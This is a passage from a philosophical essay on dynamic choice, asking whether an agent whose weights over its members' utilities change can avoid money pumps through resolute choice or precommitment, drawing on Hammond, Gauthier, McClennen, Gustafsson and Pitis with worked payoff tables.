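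This reply to the defender has a weak spot, because Hammond's proof needs a tree for every set of outcomes. If the description of an outcome includes when the agent chose it, some of those trees are impossible, since nobody can make a single choice on two dates. The proof of transitivity then fails for these outcomes, and anyone who wants to rank them all together needs a separate argument for doing so.

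### Machina on risks already run

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, criticises Hammond's premises for assuming separability, which says that branches the agent can no longer reach are irrelevant to what it should do now. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) explains that by consequentialism Machina means that the agent ignores everything except the part of the tree that follows its current choice point, and applies its original preferences to that part.

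Someone might refuse to snip the tree because snipping can expose a composite to a money pump. Suppose a composite is indifferent between A and B but prefers tossing a coin for them, because a toss gives both members a chance. (A composite that adds up weighted utilities can't have this preference, because if A and B score the same, so does the toss.) If the coin selects A and the composite then snips the tree and consults its original preferences, it again prefers a toss to A. A bookie could therefore sell it one toss after another.

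On Machina's view, the composite should remember that member 2 has already had a fair chance. A risk that an agent has borne is gone, like something it has consumed, but it can still be relevant. The composite therefore keeps A and pays nothing. This violates consistency, because the composite would have tossed a coin if it had only been offered A or a toss, but it protects the composite from this pump.

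Hammond could again include more in the description of an outcome, here the fairness of the toss, so that "A after a fair toss" differs from "A without a fair toss". That would protect his premises, but he could then no longer assume that only each member's separate chances matter.

Machina's criticism is a good reason to doubt that every rational agent must satisfy independence, but it doesn't help a composite whose weights change. Machina's agent acts on the preferences it had at the start, adjusted for the risks it has run, so it carries out its plans. The running example involves no risk, so Machina's agent would keep using the weights (0.7, 0.3) at date 1 and would turn down the second swap.

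### McClennen on consistency

Hammond names the philosopher Edward McClennen, along with Machina, as one of the few critics who understood the theory. McClennen objects that the premises assume what a resolute chooser denies. Suppose a composite decides at date 0 to hold A throughout. If it is resolute, it turns down B at date 1 because of that decision, although it would otherwise have accepted B. Consistency requires the same behaviour with or without the earlier decision, and so excludes resolute choice from the outset.

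Hammond answers that an earlier recommendation is irrelevant once the agent reaches the later point, unless the agent remembers it as a resolution that matters. In that case, the outcomes should record whether the agent kept the resolution. On Hammond's account, the composite would turn down a free swap at date 1 only if breaking the resolution were bad enough to outweigh the four units of W by which it then prefers B. McClennen's resolute chooser would keep the plan even if breaking it made the outcome no worse, so recording resolutions in the outcomes doesn't capture McClennen's idea.

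### Prerationality

Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) rebuilds the argument around regret. Hammond told Grilo that he considers this version an advance on the 1988 paper. The 2022 paper begins with a story from the statistician Leonard Savage about a man buying a car for $2,134.56. With a radio, the car would cost $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling to him. But he realises that if he already owned the car, he certainly wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Buying the radio would be a mistake he could have recognised in advance. Hammond uses "regret" for this kind of mistake, not for bad luck or the unpleasant feeling of having chosen wrongly.

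The new argument starts from preferences between pairs of lotteries. For each event (something the agent might learn about the world), a "base relation" specifies which of two lotteries is regrettable if the other was available. The family of relations is prerational if some rule for behaviour in all finite decision trees always avoids regrettable results.

Hammond proves that a family is prerational exactly when it meets three conditions. Each relation must be complete and transitive, and must satisfy independence. The relations for different events must also be consistent with each other, so if you prefer one lottery to another given that it rains, you must still prefer it when both come with the same prize for dry weather.

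Hammond no longer assumes consistency separately. He defines an agent's actual behaviour at a choice point by the plan it makes on arriving there, so that behaviour is the same whether we look at the whole tree or only the part that remains. He considers it irrelevant whether earlier plans were different. This won't persuade McClennen, because Hammond lets the new plan depend only on the remaining tree, while a resolute chooser's plan also depends on its earlier decisions.

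The new version shows the difference between scheduled changes of weight and changes that respond to news. In the running example, the composite learns nothing between date 0 and date 1, so the event is the same on both dates. A single base relation would then have to rank A above B and B above A, which is impossible in a prerational family.

Critch and Russell's robot, which divides a cake between Alice and Bob, is different because it learns the cake's colour. It can decide from the start to score a division at 0.45 times Alice's utility plus 0.05 times Bob's if the cake is red, and the other way round if it is green. Hammond shows that a prerational family with continuous preferences can have scores that differ between states of the world. To get ordinary probabilities and a single utility function, he must also assume that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state. The robot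 doesn't meet that assumption but is still prerational.

In the talk *Prerational Social Preferences with Risk, Uncertainty, and Enlivenment*, Hammond (2022) applies these ideas to groups and also fixes the weights. He imagines an impartial benefactor who treats every person's position as equally likely and therefore ranks social options by the average of everyone's utilities. The utility functions already include all comparisons between people, so there are no separate weights to change.

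The January 2026 paper keeps this theory for trees that the agent can fully describe. It adds trees that grow in ways the agent couldn't have predicted, which Hammond calls enlivened. He now treats the naive sailors as people whose model of the voyage left out the Sirens. The best an agent can do in such cases is choose well given the model it has, using rough estimates for the parts it can't work out. That might excuse a composite that didn't know its weights could change. But a composite that knows its schedule can describe the whole tree, so the 2022 argument applies to it unchanged.

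## Whether resolve protects the composite

The composite that foresees its own change of mind pays six euros to avoid the chance to buy B. It could have saved the money if it could have trusted itself to refuse B. Edward McClennen argued in 1985, and at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), that rational agents can trust themselves in this way if they are resolute and keep to the plans they adopt.

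At date 0, the composite's best plan is to refuse both of the bookie's offers and keep A without paying, which scores 7. A resolute composite adopts this plan and declines the protection. At date 1 it would prefer to buy B, by 4 to 3, but it sticks to the plan and refuses, so the bookie gets nothing. *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of McClennen's book, describes a similar exploiter, an entrepreneur who charges sophisticated choosers a modest fee. They accept, although they could do better however events turn out.

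Resolve also prevents the waste that foresight does not. The composite that chose between (4, 0) and (0, 8), and then between (8, 0) and (0, 4), ended with (4, 4) when (8, 8) was available. If it is resolute, it picks the plan with the highest score at date 0, which is (4, 0) followed by (8, 0), and gets (12, 0). This may be hard on member 2, but no other available total is better for one member and at least as good for the other.

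The same is true in every tree the composite can survey in advance. A composite that carries out the plan that is best at date 0 gets the outcome with the highest W at date 0. Any outcome that dominated it would have had a higher W, so the composite would have planned for that instead. Rabinowicz likewise grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser. The dispute is about whether a composite has any reason to be resolute once its weights have changed.

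### A game of trust

We can model the two members as players in a game. Member 1 has most of the weight at date 0, so member 1 decides whether to buy protection. Member 2 has most of the weight at date 1, so member 2 decides whether to keep the plan.

| What happens | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, plan kept | 10 | 0 |
| Protection bought | 4 | −6 |
| No protection, plan broken at date 1 | −3 | 7 |

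Each member gets six units more if both keep the plan than if member 1 buys protection. But once member 1 has gone without protection, member 2 gets 7 by breaking the plan and 0 by keeping it. Member 1 expects member 2 to break the plan, so it buys protection and gets 4 instead of −3. Member 2 ends up with −6 because it has no way to reassure member 1.

The composite is less tempted to break the plan than member 2 is. Buying B makes member 2 seven units better off and member 1 thirteen worse off, so with the date 1 weights the composite gains only 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 13 = 1 unit. Member 2 would have to resist a gain of seven if it acted alone.

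In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) discusses a game with this structure, adapted from David Hume. Two farmers will both do better if they bring in their harvests together. The first farmer's crops ripen next week and the second's a week later. The second will help only when expecting help in return. But the first is selling up after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so has nothing to gain from returning the favour. If both are rational and both know this, each harvests alone. The first farmer is in member 2's position and would benefit from being able to give a credible assurance.

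### The case for keeping the plan

Gauthier assumes the first farmer is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will work. But you can't sincerely assure somebody that you will do something if you know you will have sufficient reason not to. A farmer who judges every action by its consequences from that moment on therefore can't give the assurance, and gets no help with the harvest.

Gauthier proposes to judge ways of deliberating instead. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible, counting both the actions it recommends and the ones it makes available. The farmer should therefore compare whole courses of action. Giving the assurance and honouring it is better than harvesting alone. Giving it and then breaking it would be better still, but nobody can choose that course as a whole, because a sincere assurance includes the intention to honour it.

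Gauthier applies the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money before you have to drink, and you keep it whether you drink or not. Kavka thought it would be irrational to drink, since by then the toxin could only make you ill. Gauthier thinks it would be rational. Suppose you could have yourself strapped to a couch overnight with a tube in your mouth and a time lock on the vial. Most people would accept this for a million dollars. Deciding to drink gets the same money without the unpleasant night, so Gauthier considers it the better way to get it. Like the straps, the composite's six-euro payment would be unnecessary if its decision were enough.

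Gauthier thinks it is rational to keep a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had made no commitment. Member 2 meets this condition, because keeping the plan gives member 2 a payoff of 0, whereas buying protection would have given −6.

The result depends on what member 1 would have done without member 2's assurance. A naive member 1 would have skipped the protection anyway, so member 2 could have had 7 without giving any assurance. By Gauthier's test, then, member 2 has a reason to keep the plan only when member 1 looks ahead.

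McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that Gauthier's case for being disposed to cooperate is logically independent of his view about which cooperative schemes are fair. The composite's plan gives member 1 ten units and member 2 none, and member 2 could think this unfair and still have Gauthier's reason to keep to the plan.

### Which plans pass the test

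Gauthier's agent has the same aim throughout, which is to make its life go as well as possible. In a footnote, Gauthier sets aside people who change their minds because their values or priorities have changed, and the composite is such a case. At date 1, it could use either its old weights or its new ones to judge whether it is better off than it would have been without the commitment.

The plan to refuse both offers benefits both members, so the choice of weights doesn't matter there. The choice does matter in the basic pump, where the composite starts with B. Its best plan at date 0 is to buy A for three euros and keep it, which gives the members (7, −3). A composite that looked ahead but made no commitment would keep B, which gives them (0, 10). Under the old weights, the plan is worth 4 and keeping B is worth 3. Under the new weights, the plan is worth 0 and keeping B is worth 7.

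Suppose the composite must pass the test by the weights it has at each date. It then can't commit itself to buying A and keeping it, but it doesn't need to, since foresight already leads it to keep B for free. In the example with two choices, the requirement changes the result:

| Plan | Total | W at date 0 | W at date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment: (4, 0), then (0, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Best plan at date 0: (4, 0), then (8, 0) | (12, 0) | 8.4 | 3.6 |
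| Alternative plan: (0, 8), then (8, 0) | (8, 8) | 8 | 8 |

The plan for (12, 0) fails at date 1, because 3.6 is less than the 4 the composite would have had without a commitment. The plan for (8, 8) passes on both dates. It still takes some resolve, because at date 1 the composite would gain 0.4 units by taking (0, 4) instead of (8, 0).

This conditional resolve also protects the composite from dominated outcomes. Suppose the composite chose the best plan, by its date 0 weights, among those that pass, and another available plan was better for one member and no worse for the other. That other plan would score higher on every date, so it would also pass, and the composite would have chosen it. The members therefore need a much weaker kind of resolve than always following the plan that looked best on the first day.

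McClennen's own view seems close to this. According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he holds that the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice gives the best outcome for the selves together. In a later essay he applied the idea to groups. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a book of essays for Gauthier, says he proposed that people commit themselves to rules to reach results that aren't Pareto-dominated.

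Risk makes Gauthier's test harder to use. In one of his examples, helping each other is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, and harvesting alone is worth 5. An assurance looks worthwhile, since its expected value is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. But if the farmer is unlucky, honouring it leaves him worse off than if he had never given it, so he wouldn't honour it. The neighbour knows this and refuses to help, because help that is returned only 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who can get 9 by not helping.

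Gauthier answers that people can adopt a policy and compare it as a whole with having none. A farmer who gives many such assurances may come out ahead overall, which gives him a reason to honour even the ones that turn out badly for him. The couple who take turns having the bigger say could use the same reasoning. Turning down the bookie goes against the preference of whoever has the bigger say that month, but over a year the policy saves the couple thirty-six euros.

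### The case for breaking it

Gauthier's critics agree that it pays to be the kind of agent who keeps such plans, but they deny that this makes it rational to keep them. Derek Parfit, in the same book of essays, argues that acting on a disposition can be irrational even if it was rational to acquire it. In an older example of Parfit's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robber threatens a man's family, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, but what he then does, such as inviting the robber to kill his children, is irrational.

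Gauthier replies that this makes rationality self-defeating, because a rational person would have to find a way around their own rationality. He admits that such a view is not formally contradictory, and argues only that we should prefer an account without this defect when one is available. That is a reason to favor his theory, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that being rational sometimes leaves a person worse off.

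Bratman (1992) argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that it is often reasonable to act on an earlier intention even if you would have dropped it had you stopped to reconsider. Reconsidering takes time, can upset other plans that depend on the intention, and makes you a less reliable partner, so people do well to have habits of not reconsidering.

But Bratman makes an exception for cases where changing course would obviously be worth the trouble. He takes the problem from J. J. C. Smart's criticism of rule utilitarianism, the theory that we should follow the rules with the best consequences. Suppose you promised something to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking the promise would now do the most good. Smart thought that if you accept the rule about promises only because of its consequences, it is superstition to keep this one. Bratman thinks that drinking the toxin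 would be a similar mistake. By the afternoon, you know that drinking can't change whether you get the money and will only make you ill.

Bratman would presumably want the composite to buy B at date 1 if reopening the question did not itself lower W, since the composite can see that buying B would gain it one unit. If the members would have to spend an evening arguing about it, and that lowered W by more than one unit, the composite could reasonably let the plan stand. This protection is weak, because the bookie can cut the price of B to one euro and raise the gain to three units.

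Smart charges the rule utilitarian with defending a rule by one standard and then refusing to apply that standard to the act. The charge doesn't exactly fit a composite that keeps its plan, because the composite adopted the plan under one set of weights and has a reason to break it under another. But that difference does little to justify keeping the plan, since the original justification relied on weights the composite no longer has.

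Another of Bratman's conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that planners should consider how they will see things when the plan is over. This supports resisting a temptation that will pass. If the composite's weights returned to (0.7, 0.3) at a date 2, it would then regret having bought B. But in the running example they don't return, so at the end the composite still gives B with three euros less a higher score than A, and it would regret having kept the plan. Bratman later suggested that a planner may be under rational pressure to change the preferences themselves.

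Bratman also conjectures that resolute strategies may suit artificial planners. Smart's problem arises because one agent has to defend both the rule and the act. An engineer can choose the strategy with the best results and build a system that follows it without reconsidering. The members of a composite could likewise write the rules and leave someone else to apply them.

Of the objections to resolve, Gustafsson's bears most directly on the table of payoffs. When the composite adopts the plan, the alternative is to buy protection, so member 2 compares 0 with −6. By date 1 the chance to buy protection is gone. Member 2 now compares 0 with 7, and the composite compares 3 with 4. The composite has already avoided the six-euro fee, so keeping the plan does nothing further to avoid it.

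This objection relies on the kind of separability that Machina criticised in Hammond's argument. In Gustafsson's version, decision-tree separability, what is rational at a choice point depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from it. A resolute composite violates this, just as it violates Hammond's consistency condition, because it turns down B only if it has a plan to keep A.

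*Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, a study of McClennen's book, reports that McClennen finds two unstated premises in arguments from exploitation. These are separability and plan reduction, which requires an agent to value a plan just as it values the prospect the plan leads to. Gustafsson assumes separability openly and defends it by attacking resolve. But a resolute chooser rejects separability, so Gustafsson needs reasons that don't already depend on it.

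### Six ways of being resolute

Gustafsson argues that resolve seems plausible only until someone explains how it is supposed to work. He rejects all six explanations he finds in the literature. His objections concern a single agent whose preferences stay the same, so it is an open question how well they apply to a composite agent whose members' weights shift.

The simplest explanation is that a resolute agent acts against its preferences. At date 1, the composite prefers B and refuses it. Gustafsson replies that your preferences between outcomes should already take account of everything you care about, so it is irrational to choose what you prefer less. In a composite, keeping the plan goes against member 2's preference but not member 1's, since member 1 has wanted A all along. This is less strange than one person knowingly choosing the worse option, because people in groups often put up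 with decisions they dislike. But W is supposed to combine what all the members want, and a composite that chooses the option with the lower W is giving member 1's wishes their old weight instead of their current one.

A milder approach, which Gustafsson calls conservative, is to keep the plan as long as you don't prefer to break it. His main objection is that if you don't prefer to keep it either, breaking it isn't irrational. The approach also fails to protect the composite, which prefers B at date 1. It would help only if keeping and breaking the plan were tied, for example if B cost exactly four euros.

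Resolve would give much more protection to a group that had no weights and preferred one option to another only when every member agreed. Such a group has no preference between A and B with three euros less, since the members disagree. If it kept every plan until all its members wanted to change it, member 1's objection would be enough for the group to keep A. Gustafsson would still not consider it irrational to drop the plan, and he has a separate money-pump argument against preferences with gaps of this kind. The group would also lack the weighted sum that makes an agent a composite.

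On another explanation, adopting a plan changes your preferences so that you want to carry it out. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the money-pump argument, because having to change your preferences to escape a pump suggests that something was wrong with them. For the same reason, he isn't troubled by experiments in which people avoid being pumped repeatedly. If they do so by revising their preferences, they have drawn the conclusion that money-pump arguments are meant to support.

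The members' utility functions are fixed, so the composite can revise its preferences only by revising its weights, though it needn't restore them completely. If member 1's share of the weight at date 1 is s, A scores 10s and B for three euros scores 7 − 10s, so the composite keeps A as long as s is above 0.35. It keeps A even if B is free when s is above 0.5. Either way, the composite escapes by undoing part of the scheduled change, so defending it this way means conceding that the change was the problem. The concession is narrower than in Gustafsson's case, though, because the fault lies in switching weights. The new weights would have been harmless if the composite had used them from the start.

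Revising weights is also easier to imagine than revising desires, because the members only have to agree on how much say each of them has. But the composite has to make this agreement at date 0. At date 1 it would refuse to hand influence back to member 1, because it scores the result of doing so at 3 and the result of leaving things alone at 4. Gustafsson objects that an agent who can make the agreement has an extra option that wasn't in the original tree, and that taking this option might involve a large loss. If the composite lost more than six units of W by drawing up the agreement, it would rather pay the bookie.

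He makes the same point about the idea that adopting a plan leaves you unable to break it. He also finds that idea implausible as an account of ability, since a person who has decided to refuse an offer can still accept it. It is less implausible for a group. If selling A requires both members' signatures, member 2 can't sell it alone. But then the signature requirement prevents the sale, so this is a form of precommitment, not resolve.

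A composite might instead have a second-order preference for being steadfast that overrides its preference for B. Gustafsson answers that if you care about being steadfast, that should be part of your ordinary preferences. The objection is stronger against a composite. If no member cares about steadfastness for its own sake, Harsanyi's condition prevents the composite from caring about it, just as it did with dates.

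If some member does care whether the composite kept its plan, the descriptions of the outcomes should include whether it did, as Hammond also proposed. This is the last of the six accounts, and Gustafsson objects that it makes no sense to care about this. The reasons for adopting a plan may have disappeared, and having once decided to do something is not a reason to do it. He also doesn't think it is rational to care about being money-pumped as such, because by the time you could complete the pump, your chance of keeping the original good for free is a sunk cost.

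An aversion to being pumped would do only part of what resolve does. If the aversion were worth more than one unit, the composite would refuse to pay the six euros at date 0. But at date 1, buying B for three euros is an ordinary purchase, with no pump left to avoid. The composite would therefore buy B and abandon its plan, though the bookie would at least have to hand over B.

With several members, though, there can be a good reason to care about a plan. Member 1 could have had 4 by insisting on protection, and gets −3 if member 2 breaks the plan. Someone who gives up a safe option because of an agreement may well resent losing by it, and the person who broke the agreement may feel guilty. If breaking the plan hurts member 1 by more than about 3.3 further units, or member 2 by more than about 1.4, the composite prefers to keep A at date 1. Gustafsson's doubts about caring about your own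 past decisions don't obviously apply to people who let each other down. But these feelings protect the composite by changing its members' utilities. This defence isn't available in the running example, because the members care only about the goods and the money.

More recent work on temptation offers a way to avoid some losses without resolve. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman about projects such as writing a memo. One more second of browsing the web never makes the difference, but enough of them will ruin the memo. They argue that you don't need to have planned when to stop, as long as you give up what would be best at the moment often enough. This works because no single lapse matters, so it doesn't help the composite, which loses A after a single purchase at date 1.

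### Following the best policy from the start

Some online replies to Gustafsson try to avoid relying on a struggle between a plan and a later preference. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects that his agents treat each trade as their last, though they could look at the full decision tree. *On Money-Pump Arguments* objects that his whole argument relies on decision-tree separability, which an updateless agent doesn't satisfy. At each point, such an agent follows the policy that was best at the start, rather than choosing what looks best now.

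An updateless composite would turn down both of the bookie's offers, as a resolute one does. Its one advantage over the resolute composite is that it doesn't need to have made a plan. If nobody thought about B at date 0, it can still work out at date 1 what it would have planned, and refuse.

The complaint about memory applies only to the simplest pump, which Gustafsson himself finds unconvincing. In his later pumps, the agents know the whole decision tree, and they pay because they expect to act on the preferences they will have later, as separability requires.

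The appeal to updatelessness addresses the right premise, separability, but doesn't refute it. It shows that an agent could violate separability and avoid every pump. Someone who accepts separability can agree and still hold that this agent chooses irrationally at date 1. Avoiding pumps is also too easy to show that an agent is rational. The professor with cyclic preferences could follow a policy of never accepting the trade that would complete a pump, but few people would take this as evidence that his preferences were rational. The policy might also require him to turn down a contract he prefers to the one he has.

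A composite also has to settle which date counts as the start. An updateless agent is usually one that keeps to its original policy despite what it later learns. The composite learns nothing between the two dates, so it would have to disregard a change in its own weights, and it needs a reason to let the earlier weights decide. If it treats date 1 as a new start, it buys B. In the example with two choices, the best policy by the date 0 weights gives the members (12, 0), and the best by the date 1 weights would have given them (0, 12). Member 2 could fairly object to letting the date decide which member gets nothing.

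## Whether precommitment protects the composite, and at what price

When the composite pays the bookie six euros to cancel the sale of B, it is buying a precommitment, because the bookie removes an option that the composite would otherwise take at date 1. A composite that could remove the option itself wouldn't need the bookie. It wouldn't need resolve either, because it would never have to turn down something it preferred. Laibson points out in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* that people who discount the future hyperbolically have a motive to constrain their later choices. Any composite that knows its weights are about to shift against its plan has the same motive.

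### Three devices

In the pump where the bookie sells protection, the composite starts with A, and at date 1 the bookie will offer it B in exchange for A plus three euros.

At date 0, the composite could remove the option to sell A by giving A to a friend who will return it only after the bookie has left town. It would then end up with A and all its money. At date 0, that outcome scores 7 and accepting the bookie's protection scores 1, so the composite would decline the protection.

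The composite could instead penalise selling A. At date 1, buying B will score 4 and keeping A will score 3, so keeping A becomes the better choice if selling it forfeits a deposit of more than one euro. A bookie who gave B away would raise the gain from trading to four units, so a deposit of slightly more than four euros protects against any bookie who doesn't pay the composite to trade. The composite never loses the deposit, because it never sells. Penalties can also come from outside. Köszegi (2005), in *On the feasibility of market solutions to self-control problems*, considers adjusting the prices of harmful goods such as tobacco until buyers take full account of the future harm from consuming them.

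The composite could instead fix its weights. If the weights (0.7, 0.3) still apply at date 1, A scores 7 and buying B for three euros scores 0, so the composite won't buy B from the bookie.

All three devices also stop the basic pump, in which the composite starts with B. A composite with foresight alone keeps B, but one that can bind itself buys A for three euros and then refuses to swap back. It does this because buying A scores 4 and keeping B scores 3. The bookie makes one ordinary sale, and Member 2 gets −3 instead of the 10 that keeping B would have given.

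The composite needs the device at date 0, before it answers the bookie's first offer. By date 1 it would no longer want one.

The devices differ when an unexpected offer arrives. Suppose a stranger turns up at date 1 and offers to swap A for a third good, worth 12 to member 1 and 2 to member 2. Both members want it. But the friend won't release A, and losing the deposit would cost more than the two units the composite would gain. Only the composite with fixed weights can accept. Fixed weights also cover every pair of goods, while a lock or a deposit covers only the trades it was designed for. On the other hand, anyone can check whether A is in the friend's cupboard, and it is much harder to check how a couple or a committee is weighing its members. (If the members discount the future differently or disagree about the facts, the composite would have to commit itself to its plan weights, which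 move.)

### A binding act is another option

All three devices add an option that wasn't in the original tree. Gustafsson makes the same objection to some forms of resolve, using the example of Odysseus, who can sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied. The composite may do well in a tree that includes a lock, but it still loses six euros in the tree without one.

The extra option may also be expensive. If a lock costs k euros, the composite has these choices at date 0:

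| Choice at date 0 | Outcome | W at date 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, with no lock | B, three euros poorer | 0 |
| Pay the bookie | A, six euros poorer | 1 |
| Buy a lock | A, k euros poorer | 7 − k |

The composite buys the lock if its price k is below 6. Above that, it pays the bookie as before. Unless the lock is free, buying it only reduces the loss, and the outcome is still Pareto-dominated. If the lock costs two euros, the members get 8 and −2, and both would have been two units better off if the composite had kept A.

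Gustafsson's objection matters if the pump is used as evidence against the composite's preferences, because that evidence comes from the decision tree without a lock. A couple who only want to keep their six euros can ignore the objection, but they need to know how much a lock costs.

### When a lock holds

The composite can pay to open most locks. Let r be the cost in euros of opening this one at date 1. Buying B for three euros would gain the composite one unit, so it opens the lock if r is below 1. If B costs p euros, the gain is 4 − p, and the lock holds only if r is larger than 4 − p. A bookie can therefore defeat a weak lock by lowering the price of B.

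A lock that fails leaves the composite worse off than having no lock. The composite ends up with B and 3 + r euros less, which scores −r at date 0, whereas it would have scored 0 without a lock. A sophisticated composite foresees this and would refuse such a lock even if it were free.

A completely naive composite wouldn't buy the lock either, since it expects to keep A without help. The likely buyer knows that it will want B, but naively assumes that the lock will stay shut. Suppose it pays two euros for a lock that costs half a euro to open. At date 1 it opens the lock and buys B for three euros. It has now spent 5.5 euros in total, so each member has lost 2.5 units on the lock and gained nothing from it.

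Misjudging the weights can have the same effect. A composite that expects weights of (0.4, 0.6) at date 1 thinks it would gain one unit by buying B for one euro, so a lock that costs two euros to open looks strong enough. With the true weights of (0.3, 0.7), the gain is three units, so the composite opens the lock.

Laibson's lecture notes *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) list the conditions for a commitment contract to work. The buyer must be sophisticated, and the contract must allow for many contingencies. The risk of a mistake must be small, because an irreversible contract makes mistakes permanent. No third party may be able to undo the contract. The composite's arrangement with its friend could easily fail this last condition. Even if the friend keeps A until date 2, the composite can trade it away at date 1 by taking B from another bookie in return for three euros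 and a promise to deliver A later.

### Who would agree to fix the weights?

Fixing the weights at (0.7, 0.3) helps member 1 in every case below, where the composite has foresight and starts with A. Whether it helps member 2 depends on what would have happened otherwise.

| Situation | Members get, if weights change | Members get, if weights stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| B will cost three euros, and the bookie sells protection for six | (4, −6) | (10, 0) |
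| B will cost three euros, and nobody sells protection | (−3, 7) | (10, 0) |
| B will be free, and there is no bookie | (0, 10) | (10, 0) |

In the first case, both members gain six units and both would sign. In the other two, member 2 would refuse unless it got something in return. When B is free, member 1 gains 10 and member 2 loses 10, so even if member 1 could transfer utility unit for unit, fully compensating member 2 would use up the whole gain.

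The members could toss a fair coin for A or B, which would give each 5 on average. Member 2 would still rather wait for the 10, so the coin is a compromise only for members who think neither is entitled to benefit from the schedule. They would also have to bind themselves to the result, because otherwise the composite would swap A for B at date 1 whenever the coin had selected A.

It isn't obvious that member 2 should have a veto. If the composite can fix its weights the way it makes any other decision at date 0, it compares 7 with 3 and fixes the weights despite member 2's objection. For a person whose members are motives, there may be no other way to decide. For the couple whose main earner retires in June, fixing the weights looks more like a grab for power, because the main earner would be using the bigger say that comes with a salary to keep that say after the salary stops.

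The threat of exploitation doesn't settle which weights to fix, because any fixed weights will stop the pumps:

| Fixed weights | Starts with A, bookie sells protection | Starts with B, bookie offers two swaps |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | Keeps A: (10, 0) | Buys A and keeps it: (7, −3) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Keeps A: (10, 0) | Keeps B: (0, 10) |
| (0.3, 0.7) | Buys B and keeps it: (−3, 7) | Keeps B: (0, 10) |

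None of these outcomes is dominated. Each member can truthfully tell the other that fixing the weights would protect them both, while proposing the weights that suit it best.

### Commitments that lapse or fade

A composite can also commit itself for a limited time, which Pitis proposes as a way to keep the first day's weights from ruling every later day. Treating each day as a separate generation and adding up all their preferences, each with a positive weight, doesn't solve the problem, because over an infinite future with bounded utilities, some finite run of early generations still decides everything. Pitis also considers choosing the fixed routine with the best average day. In the example of the work and play motives, that means working forever, which is worth 3.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20 to the first day's chooser and hurts nobody later, but this rule misses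 that plan.

Pitis's solution relies on the agent choosing on the first day caring little about the distant future. To that agent, playing once and then working for 30 days is worth about 3.09, which is more than working forever, whatever happens afterwards.

With N-step commitment, the composite follows its plan weights for N days and then returns to its original weights. In the example, it plays on the first day of each N-day block and works on the others. A bookie could still sell the composite a working day and then a way out of that day, but only once per block, when the weights reset.

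Historical discounting replaces the sudden reset with a gradual one. Each day, the composite mixes its plan weights with the weights it would choose afresh:

new weight = η × (old weight × δᵢ/δ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight.

Here δᵢ is the member's discount factor, δ is the composite's own, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. If η is 1, the composite follows its plan weights forever, and if η is 0, it starts afresh every day. Suppose η is 0.95 and δ is 0.9. After one day, the play motive's weight is 0.95 × 0.5/0.9 + 0.05 ≈ 0.578, and the work motive's is still 1. Playing then scores 0.5 × 0.578 ≈ 0.289 and working scores 0.3, so the composite works. It never plays again, because the play motive's weight keeps falling.

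Pitis then tests the method on a person whose values change. Over the first ten days, the old play motive gradually gives way to a new one that values only occasional play and has a discount factor of 0.9. The work motive's weight doesn't change. The last column shows how much each course of action is worth to the chooser on the first day.

| η | Best course of action | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
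| 0 or 0.30 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 days, then play every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | Play once, then work for ever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.95, the first day's chooser gives up only about 1% of the best possible value, and later choosers still get the occasional play they have come to want.

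Historical discounting would also help the composite in the running example, but only for a while. Neither member discounts the future, so member 1's weight at date 1 would be 0.7η + 0.3(1 − η) = 0.3 + 0.4η. The composite refuses B at three euros if η is above 0.125, and refuses it even for free if η is above 0.5. But if there are more dates and the schedule stays at (0.3, 0.7) from date 1 on, this protection can run out. With η at 0.8, member 1's weight is 0.62 at date 1, 0.556 at date 2, 0.505 at date 3 and 0.464 at date 4, when the composite starts to prefer B. A bookie who sold A to a naive composite at date 0 could wait until the preference for B approached the full four units, so the two sales could still bring in almost eight euros.

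### Would the members commit of their own accord?

So far, the two members have agreed to bind themselves only when both would otherwise lose. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that members of a group have reason to bind themselves in many more cases, and will tend to sign contracts until the group acts like a single utility maximiser. They consider groups with incomplete preferences, in which each member has a veto.

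John and David are sharing a pizza and get three chances to trade it for another, randomly chosen one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John agrees to accept the first trade and David agrees to accept the second.

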